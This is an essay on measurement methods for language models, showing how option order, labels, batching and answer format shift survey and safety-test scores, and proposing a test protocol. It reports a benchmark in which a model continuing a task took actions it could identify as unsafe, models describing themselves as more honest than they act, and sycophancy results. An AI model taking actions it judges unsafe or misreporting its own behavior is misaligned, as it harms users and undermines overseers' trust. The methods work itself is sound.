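Seven of the 13 qualities were significantly more popular near the top of the card. Good manners fell from fifth place in the overall ranking to eleventh when it moved from the top to the bottom. The effect was stronger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies, as the satisficing explanation predicts. The people who saw the standard order were better educated, so assignment to the two cards was not perfectly random, but Krosnick and Alwin think this made the effect look smaller than it was.

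This theory of human responses doesn't predict whether a language model will favor the first options or the last. A prompt is written, like the card, which suggests primacy, but a model processes the whole list instead of stopping at the first acceptable option. The list also stays in the model's context, so the memory explanation for recency doesn't apply either.

### From the letter A to the end of the list

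Early tests found that models favored a particular letter. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. They varied the order of the answers, kept the letters in alphabetical order, and measured how much probability each model gave to each letter. They then calculated the A-bias for a question with k options:

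A-bias = average probability of "A" over all orders − 1/k

Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.9 on a two-option question, whichever answer is labelled A. Its A-bias is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Averaging over both answer orders gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so the model looks indifferent, like Gemma 4 in Foster's game.

All 43 models had a substantial bias towards the option labelled A. When averaged over the different option orders, the base models' answers were close to uniformly random on every question. On average, models' answers were no closer to those of the US population than to a uniform distribution. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used this to reinterpret earlier claims that models represent some social groups better than others, because a model that answers almost at random will seem closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. This applies less to models tuned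 to follow instructions, whose averaged answers varied more between questions.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also cite a study from the same year in which Tjuatja and colleagues changed survey questions in ways known to affect people's answers. The models generally did not react as people do.

Later tests with survey scales found a preference for the end of the list. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, 25 times each. All nine models chose the answer that normally came first more often when it came last. The increase ranged from 5% to 2,027%, with a median of 82%.

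The largest figure, for Llama 3.1 8B, means the model chose those answers about 21 times as often. It gave at most 1,550 answers in each order, so in the original order it must have chosen the first option rarely, no more than about 73 times (5%).

Larger models were generally more stable, but size does not explain all the differences. Reversing the options left the distribution of answers exactly the same for 69% of questions in Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% in Llama 3.3 70B, 68% in the much smaller Mistral 7B, and 0% in the smallest Llama model.

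The title calls these biases human-like, but Krosnick and Alwin expect recency when people hear the options and primacy when they read them. It is also somewhat unclear whether Rupprecht and colleagues changed only the position of the answers. Their example of a reversed scale keeps each number with its answer, which would isolate position, but their description of the method renumbers the answers.

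Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*. They had Phi-3-mini, a small model, answer 193 World Values Survey questions as members of ten social groups, and flipped the answer scale in half of the runs. After they converted all answers back to the original direction, the average differed between the two versions by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction of a recency effect.

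That shift was much larger than the difference between the simulated liberals and conservatives. Liberals averaged 0.48 and conservatives 0.44 with the original scale, compared with 0.26 and 0.27 with the flipped scale. Averages over so many topics can hide political differences on individual questions, but if a researcher had used one scale direction for liberals and the other for conservatives, most of the difference between their averages would have come from the scale direction.

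Williams and colleagues deal with the effect by combining equal numbers of answers from both versions. This balances the average but makes the answers look more varied. If half of them average 0.47 and the other half 0.26, combining them adds (0.21/2)², or about 0.011, to the variance. The paper uses variance to measure the diversity of simulated opinions, and the total variance for these simulations was about 0.075. Some of the apparent disagreement between simulated people therefore comes from the difference in layout.

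Larger models are also affected. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They varied the direction of the scale and whether the model replied with a number or with the full text of an answer. Either change often shifted the average by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a 0–1 scale. Reversing the scale could therefore change a study's conclusion about which country a model resembles.

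### Position or label?

Reversing a lettered list usually changes both the position and the letter of every answer. To separate the two effects, a researcher can test every combination of order and lettering. Suppose an item asks whether obedience or independence matters more in a child. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| First line of the list | Second line of the list | Probability of "obedience" |
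|---|---|---|
| A. Obedience | B. Independence | 0.45 |
| B. Obedience | A. Independence | 0.25 |
| A. Independence | B. Obedience | 0.65 |
| B. Independence | A. Obedience | 0.85 |

When obedience comes last, its average probability is (0.65 + 0.85)/2 = 0.75. When it comes first, the average is (0.45 + 0.25)/2 = 0.35, so the position effect is 0.40 in favor of the last place. When obedience has the letter A, its average is (0.45 + 0.85)/2 = 0.65, compared with 0.45 when it has the letter B, so the label effect is 0.20 in favor of A. Averaging over all four prompts balances both effects and gives 0.55, a slight preference for obedience.

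Most studies would compare only the first and third rows, where the letters stay in alphabetical order. The probability rises from 0.45 to 0.65, which looks like a recency effect of 0.20. The real position effect is twice as large, but when obedience moves to the end it also loses the favored letter, which lowers its probability. If the two effects were equally strong, this comparison would show no change, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the format does not affect the model's answers.

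The same problem affects a case in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), an audit of models built to choose between fixed options. One of them, Laya, gave the answer "A" a probability of 0.83 when A stood for poor people and 0.84 when it stood for rich people. Its choice depended on the format rather than the group. But if A came first both times, as it would in an ordinary swap, the case can't show whether Laya preferred the letter A or the first position.

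Studies that separate the effect of an option's position from the effect of its letter disagree about which is larger. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments by Zheng and colleagues on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Moving the letters to different positions had little effect on the bias toward particular options, while removing the letters lowered the bias score from 5.5 to 1.0 in GPT-3.5. This suggests that the letters were the main cause. The favored letter varied between models. On questions whose correct answers were spread evenly across the letters, LLaMA-30B chose A most often (34.6%) and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C most often (32.3%).

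*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found the opposite with legal questions, where the bias depended mainly on the options' position and secondarily on their letters. The models and questions differed from those of Zheng and colleagues, so both results may be correct.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, also report that the order of the options affects answers more than their labels do. They gave four model families several versions of each question and calculated the share of versions that received the most common answer. This share averaged 0.80 when they replaced the letters with other symbols and 0.41 when they shuffled the options. Both figures were lower for questions about values and opinions than for factual ones.

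The figure for shuffled options may be misleading, however. The paper explains that the team converted substituted symbols back to their original meanings, but is less clear about whether the team did the same for shuffled letters. If not, a model that chose the same answer every time would look inconsistent because that answer's letter kept changing. The share was 0.49 on factual questions, which is surprisingly low for questions with one correct answer.

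A model's design can remove the effect of order. The audit that included Laya also tested Von, a model that ignores the order of the options when it processes them. None of Von's answers changed when the options were swapped, compared with 22 to 33% of Laya's, depending on the category. Researchers who test ordinary chatbots can't change the model's design, so they have to vary the prompt.

### Small average effects and many changed answers

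The share of answers that go to each letter is a common measure of option bias, but it can hide how many answers depend on the format. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) shows that two different models can get the same score. Suppose two models answer two-option questions, with each answer placed under A half of the time. The first model chooses by content on 60% of the questions. On the rest it chooses by letter, always picking A on three quarters of them and always B on the others. It therefore picks A 0.60 × 50% + 0.40 × 75% = 60% of the time. The second model chooses by content on 80% of the questions and always picks A on the rest, which gives 0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 100% = 60%. Swapping the options changes the chosen answer on 40% of the questions for the first model and 20% for the second.

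Position can also change whether a model takes a side. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a social-bias test in which one of three options was "unknown". The model chose that option 92.6% of the time when it came first and about 95% of the time when it came second or third. Using a single order would have misstated the average by only 0.2 points, but on 7.8% of the items the model switched between answering and declining to answer when only the order of the options changed.

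Order effects are often small in newer models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. A verdict was only 2.1 points more likely when it came first, and the letter assigned to it made no difference. In 83% of item-model pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 33 runs, which covered both orders.

GPT-5 mini was the exception, and the direction of its bias depended on the question format. It leaned toward the first-listed option by 15.8 points when it restated its view openly, but toward the last-listed option by 12.9 points in a forced choice and by 23.3 points in a yes/no question. Primacy and recency are therefore not fixed traits of a model, and a correction estimated with one kind of question could make the bias worse with another.

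A small effect may also mean that the items were too easy to reveal a larger one. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes an experiment by Tamba, who tried every answer order on four commercial models. Position bias was statistically detectable only when a model got roughly 60 to 95% of the questions right. Above that range, models were correct so often that position could change few answers. Opinion items have no correct answers, but a strong preference for one option could hide an order effect in a similar way.

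Some conclusions hold even when the options are reordered. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) compared the everyday choices of people and six models. Reordering the options substantially changed what all six models chose, but none of the orders tested made their choices similar to people's. The finding that models and people differed was therefore more reliable than any description of what the models preferred.

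### Adding or removing an option

The set of options matters as well as their order. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality, using questions that made it choose between two groups. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries with two rating scales. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, GPT-4o again favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that answer every time.

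Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking came largely from how the question was asked. GPT-4o may still have had preferences, because a model could choose a neutral option when its preference is weak as well as when it has none. A person who says that two candidates are equally good may still choose the same one every time when forced to pick. But a forced choice doesn't measure how strong a preference is, so it is poor evidence that a model values some lives much less than others.

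### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

A researcher can also remove all the options. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested five models on 220 items, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. The models answered each version twice, once directly and once through a procedure in which three model calls received the whole question and a fourth combined their answers, for a total of 4,400 answers. Scores are the percentage of safe or correct answers, and differences were calculated before rounding.

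| Test | Items | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated views) | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ (social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 points |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

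The models looked safer on all three safety tests, but less knowledgeable on MMLU, when they answered in their own words instead of choosing from listed options. The format also changed which model looked least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 scored highest with multiple choice, at 57.1% against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus overtook it with open-ended questions, at 75.0% against 60.0%.

The differences have plausible explanations. In the multiple-choice sycophancy test, the prompt includes the answer that flatters the user, so the model only has to select it. In MMLU, the printed options help because recognizing a correct answer is easier than recalling it. Part of the MMLU gap arose because a few questions made little sense without their options. Removing three such questions reduced the gap among direct answers from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

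However, Gringras used a fixed rule to extract the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers and another language model to judge the open-ended ones. The gaps between the two formats may therefore reflect differences in scoring as well as changes in the models' behavior.

Suppose a model gives an independent answer 40% of the time in both formats. If the judge mistakes a third of the sycophantic answers for independent ones, the open-ended score will be 40% + 60%/3 = 60%. This error would create a 20-point gap, about the size of the one Gringras found, without any change in behavior.

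The evidence does not suggest that the judge was lenient on every test. The same judge model scored the factual questions about AI, and scores there were almost equal in the two formats, although ten items are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. A check of 30 open-ended BBQ answers found none that the judge had wrongly passed. But the judge followed different instructions for each test, so these results are only weak evidence about its leniency on the sycophancy items, where the gap was largest. A cleaner experiment would have the models write out their chosen multiple-choice answers in full, then have the same judge score these and the open-ended answers without being told which format each came from.

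Another of Gringras's experiments avoids the scoring problem by scoring every final answer with the same rule. It used a procedure that splits a question into parts, sends them to separate model calls and combines the results. Splitting usually removed the answer options from the intermediate calls, but the last call still included them, and the model chose one. On 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA, Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 when the question was split, and 186 when it was split but every call included the options. The corresponding figures were 162, 101 and 141 for DeepSeek V3.2, and 158, 143 and 143 for Llama 4 Maverick.

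Restoring the options recovered most of the loss in Opus and DeepSeek but none in Llama. The researchers also added an instruction to consider the options, so the improvement may not come from the options alone. Hiding the options lowered scores here, but open-ended questions raised them on the same two tests, so listing the answers does not consistently make a model look less safe.

An open-ended answer may also fail to take a side. Didenko and colleagues describe a check on CDEval, a test in which models choose between two reasonable courses of action. When GPT-4 answered six CDEval questions freely, five of its answers favored neither option. In STONIC, another test they review, models filled in a values questionnaire and also completed descriptions of situations in free text. The median rank correlation between a model's two sets of results was only 0.04, so the questionnaire barely predicted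 which values the free text would express.

### Judging, admitting and choosing an action

The options can also determine what kind of decision a model makes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, wrote 300 pairs of situations in which a model acting as an agent is about to take a certain action, such as uploading a file. The two situations in a pair are identical except for one fact that makes the action safe or unsafe, such as whether a policy allows the upload. The researchers then asked for a response in three ways:

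- Judge: the model says whether to allow or block the action.
- Admit: the model either takes the action or stops.
- Choose: the model continues the task and can take the action, do something else or stop.

The score for the first format is how much more often a model blocked the action when it was unsafe. The score for the other two is how much more often it took the action when it was safe. A score of 100 points would mean that the fact completely determined the response, and 0 that it made no difference.

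| Model | Judge | Admit | Choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |

For every model, the safety fact had its largest effect when the model judged the action and its smallest when it chose freely. When asked to judge the actions, GLM blocked 59.4% of the unsafe ones and only 0.6% of the safe ones. When it continued the task, it took the action in 98.3% of the unsafe cases and 100% of the safe ones. The low score therefore comes from GLM taking actions it could often identify as unsafe, not from excessive caution in the safe cases.

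The drop varied between models, so a researcher can't convert judgment scores into action scores by subtracting a constant. GLM ranked third when judging and last when choosing. Chen and colleagues also divided the facts into four kinds, such as missing authorization and harmful effects. Across all combinations of model and kind of fact, the judgment scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the scores for admitting an action and 0.47 with the scores for choosing one.

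The choosing format offers more options than the admitting format, and it presents the decision as the next step of a task instead of as a checkpoint. To separate these effects, the researchers tested every combination of the two differences, as in the example of obedience and independence. Presenting the decision as a checkpoint increased the effect of the safety fact in all six models, by 8.4 to 29.3 points. The effect of offering more options varied between models in both size and direction. The checkpoint version combined several cues, including an instruction to make only this decision, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

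## Which format, if any, shows the model's real disposition

A bathroom scale can read two kilograms too high because a person has a weight whether or not anyone measures it. Calling a model's score distorted in the same sense requires some other score that is right. The reference format provides that score, so its answers count as the model's own and departures from them count as error. When a study compares a battery with single items, treating the single items as the reference needs an argument, even though it is an easy assumption to make. There are at least three alternatives.

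A researcher asks a hypothetical model how well "I tell the truth even when it is awkward" describes it, on a scale from 1 to 5. The model's ratings average 3.8 when the statement appears alone in a fresh context and 4.6 when it appears in a battery of 20 personality items. The researcher then has the model work as a software agent on 100 tasks in which a test fails, and its final report mentions the failure in 60 of them. The battery may have overstated the model's honesty, or the single item may have understated it.

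### Consistent scores can still be wrong

The format that gives the most consistent scores may not be the one that shows the model's real disposition, because scores can be reliable without being valid. Reliability is how well a measurement agrees with itself across repetitions, equivalent wordings, or items about the same trait. A score is valid if it reflects what the researcher takes it to reflect. Lin illustrates the difference with a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same maximum reading every time but reveals little about the water's temperature.

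An unreliable score can't be very valid, because random error weakens its correlation with everything else. The correlation between a score and an outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a reliability of .40 caps it at about .63. But even a score with a reliability of .95 may have no relationship to the outcome.

The format itself can make answers consistent with one another. Suppose many models answer a ten-item questionnaire, and that in each answer the trait contributes 0.1 to the variance between models, response bias 0.5 and noise 0.4. If all ten statements express the trait, any two answers share the trait and the bias, so they correlate at .60. If five statements express the opposite of the trait, the researcher reverses those answers before adding up the scores. The bias then raises five scores and lowers the other five by the same amount, so it cancels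 out of the total.

| Questionnaire | Cronbach's alpha | Share of the total score's variance due to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| All ten statements express the trait | .94 | 16% |
| Five express the trait, five its opposite | .32 | 71% |

The questionnaire with the excellent alpha mostly measures bias, and the one with the poor alpha mostly measures the trait.

These invented proportions are realistic. Across 29 personality and risk instruments, Meyer and colleagues found alphas of .85 to .96 when all or nearly all items pointed the same way, and values near or below zero when the directions were balanced. The pattern held whether or not the models could see the preceding items. In a battery, earlier answers can influence later ones and raise the agreement further.

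Contreras's questionnaire about language models' own habits shows that a measure can be highly reliable but have little validity. Its five scales had alphas of at least .93, but their scores barely correlated with human ratings of behavior. Noise in the ratings doesn't explain this, since it would still have allowed correlations of .55 to .78.

### The isolated item

The argument for asking items singly is that a disposition belongs to the model, so it should not depend on which other items share the prompt. Other items do change answers, and asking an item alone removes their influence. On this view, the isolated answer is the reference, and any different answer the model gives when the item is in a battery is an error.

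Presenting each item in a fresh context leaves other influences in place, such as the instruction and the scale. Meyer and colleagues used a fresh context for each item, and response bias still dominated the differences between models. An empty conversation is also an unusual context, since few users open by asking for a rating from 1 to 5.

A defender of presenting items one at a time can make the weaker claim that this format provides a baseline. To measure how the other 19 items affect an answer, a researcher has to compare it with an answer given without them, much as a drug trial needs an untreated group. That comparison shows that the battery raised the honesty rating by 0.8, but not that the 3.8 given without the other items was correct.

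### The format in which people will use the model

Another approach is to test a model in the context where people will use it. People measure a model's dispositions to predict its behavior, which depends on context, so this test should give the best evidence. If a company moderates comments in batches of 25, a test with single comments is misleading where its results differ from those of a test with batches of 25.

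This reasoning also counts against some controlled test settings. Lin notes that scores are most repeatable at temperature zero, but that setting may be the least representative of ordinary use.

However, a general-purpose model has no single format of use. If every application has its own reference format, a score from one gives no information about another, and "disposition" only means a list of results. An average over many uses, weighted by how common each one is, is well defined and useful for prediction, but it describes the users as well as the model. The same model would look more honest in a company whose staff ask it easy questions than in one whose staff give it tasks that often fail.

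### A pattern across formats

Schwarz and Strack argued that people construct many judgments when asked for them. If models do the same, there may be no stored answer for any format to reveal, and every format helps to produce the answer given in it. A model's disposition could then only be a pattern in its answers across formats.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) looked for such patterns by presenting the same 5,144 situations in several formats. Models rated proposed responses one at a time, chose between two responses shown in both orders, and wrote their own responses. *STONIC* then ranked ten values, such as achievement and security, by how strongly each model expressed them in each format. For a typical model, the ranking from ratings correlated at .73 with the ranking from choices and at .43 with the ranking from written responses. Choices and written responses correlated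 at .50.

The lower figures are less certain because they depend on software that identifies values in text, and this software found none in almost half of the written responses. Ratings and choices, which can be compared without this software, were loosely related. A typical model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%.

Models' rankings may be more stable than their scores. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models choices between two reasonable actions, varying the topic and the role the model played. Eleven of the models also answered in a second language and at a second temperature. Scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in broadly the same order.

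Part of that stability could still come from the format. The options had a fixed order, and the answer that raised a model's score came second in 129 of the 141 items the researchers could classify. A model that simply favored second options would rank high in every condition. A pilot study found no substantial order effect, but the researchers did not record its size or which models it covered.

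More seriously for this view, the pattern depends on which formats a researcher includes. Nine questionnaires and one agent task would give a disposition that consists mostly of questionnaire answers. Chetvergov and colleagues argue against averaging for a related reason, which is that an average would conceal differences between formats. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, chose a different response in all eight comparisons that included it, and then wrote about legal options and safety.

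A defender can replace the average with a separate description for each format, saying that the model does one thing when it rates, another when it chooses, and a third when it writes. This is accurate, but it gives up the general statement that most people want from a personality score. A claim about honesty in general would be justified only where the formats agree.

### Ordinary generation

The last view is that only a model's behavior can serve as the reference, because what matters is how it responds to ordinary requests. A questionnaire can't serve as the reference because it collects self-descriptions, which can differ from behavior.

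Song and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this view. They compared questionnaire answers with the probabilities that eight open models gave to realistic replies. They built a profile of each model as follows:

1. They took 104 real questions and personal dilemmas from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five ready-made replies.
2. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking and had filled in questionnaires about their values and personality. If people with a higher score on a value tended to rate a reply as more similar (a correlation of at least .30), the reply was tagged with that value.
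3. The researchers gave a model each question without the replies and calculated how probable each reply was as a continuation.
4. They averaged the log-probabilities of the replies with the same tag, first within each question and then across questions.

For example, suppose one question has two replies tagged "benevolence", with log-probabilities of −150 and −170, and another question has one such reply, with a log-probability of −140. The averages for the two questions are −160 and −140, and the mean of these, −150, is the benevolence score. If the power score is −165, benevolence ranks higher in that model's profile.

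The table shows the average rank correlations between these profiles and the questionnaire profiles.

| Profiles compared | Ten values | Five personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | .74 | .77 |
| Generation and long questionnaire | .31 | .26 |
| Generation and short questionnaire | .28 | .11 |

The two questionnaires agreed with each other far more than either agreed with the generation profile. The models answered each questionnaire item alone, with the response scale shown in both directions, so grouping items together cannot explain the gap.

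Obvious wording can explain some of the gap between the long questionnaires and the generation profiles. When Song and colleagues made the items less obvious, agreement between the two rose from .31 to .42 for values and from .26 to .46 for traits. The rewritten questionnaires were also less internally consistent. Both changes are what one would expect if some of the original consistency came from models recognizing what the items measured. Most of the gap remained, however.

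The generation profile, which is supposed to be the reference, also depends on a scoring rule. Each additional word lowers a reply's total probability, so long replies score worse. Dividing by length reduced agreement with the long values questionnaire from .31 to −.04, so the gap between the two methods remains.

Some of the tags may also be wrong. About 46 people rated each reply, and with so few raters, a correlation of .30 arises by chance about 2% of the time. Across 5,200 combinations of reply and value, that could produce about 110 false tags, compared with the 286 tags the study used. False tags would weaken agreement with any questionnaire, even an accurate one.

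The models also did not write the replies. When the researchers sampled ten replies from each model for comparison, the most probable ready-made reply typically ranked only 9th to 11th out of 15 in four of the eight models. Song and colleagues therefore place their measure between a questionnaire and free generation.

Behavioral tasks also show format effects. Meyer and colleagues included tasks such as choosing between lotteries and found the same dependence on which option had which label, with an alpha as low as −.52 on one task. A defender of the generation view could accept this and still argue that a badly designed behavioral test can be redesigned, and that its results concern what users will encounter. A questionnaire is informative about that only if someone has shown that it predicts behavior.

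Some questionnaires might pass that test. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) object that earlier comparisons relied on broad traits, which predict specific actions poorly even in people. They instead asked 11 models about the specific behavior they would test. In an honesty task about reporting confidence, self-reports correlated at .67 with behavior when the questions and the task were in the same conversation. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing in the same tasks.

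When a model's self-report and behavior are measured in the same conversation, one can influence the other, so the correlation between them can't by itself show that a stable disposition caused both. When they were measured in separate conversations, the correlation remained for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy. The correlations come from running each model about 54 times under different settings, so they show that a model's self-reports and behavior changed together from run to run. This can happen even if the model describes itself as far more honest than it is.

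### The honesty example

The four views reach different conclusions about the invented model.

| Reference | What follows |
|---|---|
| Isolated item | The model's rating of its honesty is 3.8, and the battery inflates it by 0.8. The agent task measures something else. |
| Format of use | For a software agent, the 60% is what counts. The ratings matter only if they predict it. |
| Pattern across formats | Neither rating is inflated. The model endorses honesty more strongly among other items and admits most but not all failures. |
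| Ordinary generation | The 60% is evidence about honesty. Both ratings are evidence about how the model describes itself. |

Which format to use depends on the claim being made. To show how the other items affect a model's response, researchers need its response to the item alone as a baseline. If they want to predict what users will encounter, they need evidence of how the model behaves in use. No single row of results can support a claim as broad as "This model is honest."

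Models' descriptions of their own behavior can differ from what they do in agent tasks. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models to choose the option that best described their typical behavior on 23 dimensions, such as what they do when they cannot satisfy all of a user's constraints. It repeated each question ten times with the options shuffled, then compared the answers with the models' behavior in agent tasks. The self-reports only partly matched that behavior and did not reliably identify each model's most common behavior.

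Even so, the 60% doesn't show whether the battery inflates the rating or the single item understates it, because nobody knows what rating from 1 to 5 corresponds to admitting 60% of failures. The researcher first needs a self-report in the same units. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) uses a suitable question: out of 100 situations like this one, in how many would the model take a given action? Suppose the invented model answers 70 when asked alone and 90 in a battery. If it admits 60 failures out of 100, both answers are too high, and the battery's is further off. If it admits 92, the single item understated its honesty.

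Ranking many models would not show which format reveals a model's real disposition. If a battery adds 0.8 to every model's rating, the models' ranking and the ratings' correlation with behavior are the same in both formats.

The battery could raise the model's honesty rating by making it describe itself more favorably or only by making it less neutral. An unflattering item would help to distinguish these effects. Suppose a researcher counts the needless disclaimers in the model's answers and finds that it adds them constantly, but the model gives a neutral 3 when this item is presented alone. In the battery, the rating should fall, away from the model's actual behavior, if the model is describing itself more favorably, and rise if the model is more willing to commit to a description and that description is accurate.

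## Designing an administration protocol that resists format effects

No format gives the right score for every purpose, but a researcher can design a test so that format effects are visible and don't decide the result. The protocol below is for items that a model rates, but it also works for yes/no and multiple-choice items.

### State what the score should estimate

Before collecting answers, the researcher should write down the quantity to be estimated and the reference format. "The model's honesty" is too vague, because a battery and a single item can give different results. A testable version would be "the model's average rating of 20 statements about honesty, each asked in a fresh context after the same system prompt, with the options listed in both directions". The system prompt belongs in the definition because changing it reversed the carry-over in one of Armstrong's models.

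The researcher should also decide in advance how large a format shift has to be to matter. Gringras registered a margin of 2 percentage points before testing how scaffolds, which wrap a model in extra steps or calls, affect safety scores. A scaffold counted as harmless only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its effect lay within that margin. Two of the three scaffolds lowered scores by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but too small to matter by this rule. The rule also prevents researchers from treating a failure to find an effect in a small, noisy study as evidence that there is none.

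Deciding on the protocol early is especially important with language models because another run costs so little. Camuffo and colleagues warn that researchers can try one prompt after another until they get the result they want.

### Ask each item alone and cache the instructions

Single-item administration should be the default, because it is the only format in which other items cannot affect the answer.

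The drawback is that every request repeats the instructions. Prefix caching avoids much of the repeated computation. The provider stores the model's computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins with the same text. The stored part contains only the instructions, so caching doesn't let one item influence another.

Xie and Alanwar work out the cost per item in input tokens. Let S be the length of the shared instructions, L the length of an item, k the number of items in a batch, and c the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price. Leaving aside output tokens and the one-time cost of storing the instructions, the costs are

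single items with caching: cS + L

batches without caching: S/k + L

The table applies these formulas to 2,000 tokens of instructions, 50 tokens per item, batches of 25 and a cached price of one tenth.

| Format | Cost per item, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|
| Single items, no caching | 2,050 |
| Single items, cached instructions | 250 |
| Batches of 25, no caching | 130 |
| Batches of 25, cached instructions | 58 |

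Without caching, presenting items one at a time costs about 16 times as much as batching them. With caching, it costs about twice as much as uncached batching. Cached single items are cheaper than uncached batches when c is below 1/k, which here means batches of fewer than ten items.

To be cached, all the text that requests share has to come before the item, so an instruction such as "Answer with one number" cannot go at the end. Anthropic charges at most a tenth of the normal price for cached text, as does OpenAI from GPT-5.6 on, but both cache only prefixes of at least 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model. Many questionnaires are too short to qualify. Kreutner and colleagues' single-item requests, for example, averaged 268 tokens. Requests that short are cheap anyway, and researchers who run a model on their own hardware can cache prefixes of any length.

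### Cross the order of the options with their labels

For an item with two lettered options, the researcher should run all four combinations of order and lettering, as in the example about obedience and independence. The researcher then converts each chosen letter back to the answer it stood for and averages the four results with equal weight.

The report should also include the separate results, because the average may not resemble any of them. For one of Kang's question pairs, swapping the letters changed the QQ imbalance from large and negative to large and positive. The average was only +0.18, although the imbalance was large in both versions.

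A simpler solution is to drop the labels. Song and colleagues told models to reply with the exact wording of an option, such as "Somewhat like me", and listed the options from high to low in one version and from low to high in the other. Without labels, these two versions are enough. But replies in the option's own wording make token probabilities harder to interpret, because "Not like me" is also the beginning of "Not like me at all".

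Running every order is impractical when there are many unordered options, since even ten options have more than 3.6 million orders. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) therefore presented ten approaches to psychotherapy in ten orders, three times each, and used the same orders for every case and model. The orders came from a balanced Latin square, a design explained below that also works for ordering items.

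### Check the replies before interpreting them

Researchers should read a sample of the raw replies in each format. While testing three software frameworks, Gringras used a scoring rule that looked for a single capital letter and counted the "I" in "I can determine that" as an answer. Because one framework produced long replies and another produced single letters, the error widened the gap between them on factual questions from 15 to 48 percentage points. The planned statistical checks did not detect the error, which was found only when the raw outputs were compared.

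Researchers should also count refusals and unusable replies separately for each format. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and losing memory between conversations, in five question formats. When a question asked for the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another, 71.9% of replies were usable, compared with 92.3% for a format that described costs in words. Three models had too many missing scores to be included in the main analysis, so its results apply only to the other five.

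Researchers who use token probabilities should next check for saturation, using a threshold they chose in advance, as Kang did. Kang also checked that each label was a single token, that the labels together received more than 99% of the probability, and that sampled answers matched the probabilities. All three of these checks passed even though nearly all the pairs of questions were saturated, so a technically sound readout can still contain little information.

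For saturated items, the researcher should report which answers change between formats and should not treat the probabilities as poll percentages. Raising the temperature would make the answers more varied, but how much they varied would then depend on a setting the researcher chose. Less extreme items or a scale with more points might help.

### Include reversed or matched items

About half of the items should express the opposite of the trait. A general tendency to answer toward one end of the scale then cancels out of the score, as the formula by Meyer and colleagues shows.

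Reversed items do not remove socially desirable responding. A model that describes itself favorably will agree with "I finish my chores on time" and disagree with "I leave my chores undone", and both answers raise its conscientiousness score. If desirability is the main concern and the aim is to find which traits stand out within a profile, the researcher can use matched pairs like those Okada and colleagues built.

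### Repeat some of the items in a different format

To check whether a result depends on the format, the researcher should randomly choose a subset of items before seeing any answers and ask them again in a substantially different format.

Hung's results show why slightly varying the format is not enough. One format asked models to choose between two outcomes, and another asked them to predict which they would choose. The average rankings of the 15 outcomes from these formats correlated at .99. Two other formats offered points at an increasing cost, stated in numbers in one and in words in the other, and recorded when the model stopped accepting them. The results of these two formats correlated at .86, but the choices correlated at only .01 with the numerical version and −.29 with the verbal one. A researcher who used only choices and predicted choices would have found nearly perfect agreement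 and learned little about whether the results held in other formats.

The negative correlation could partly come from an error in scoring direction, since Hung had to write some of the wording for the verbal format. The correlation of .01 does not have this problem.

### When items have to share a context

Some studies need batteries or long conversations, either to limit cost or to match how people will use the model. In those studies, the researcher should divide the items into new random batches for each repeat, because reordering the same batch still presents each item with the same other items.

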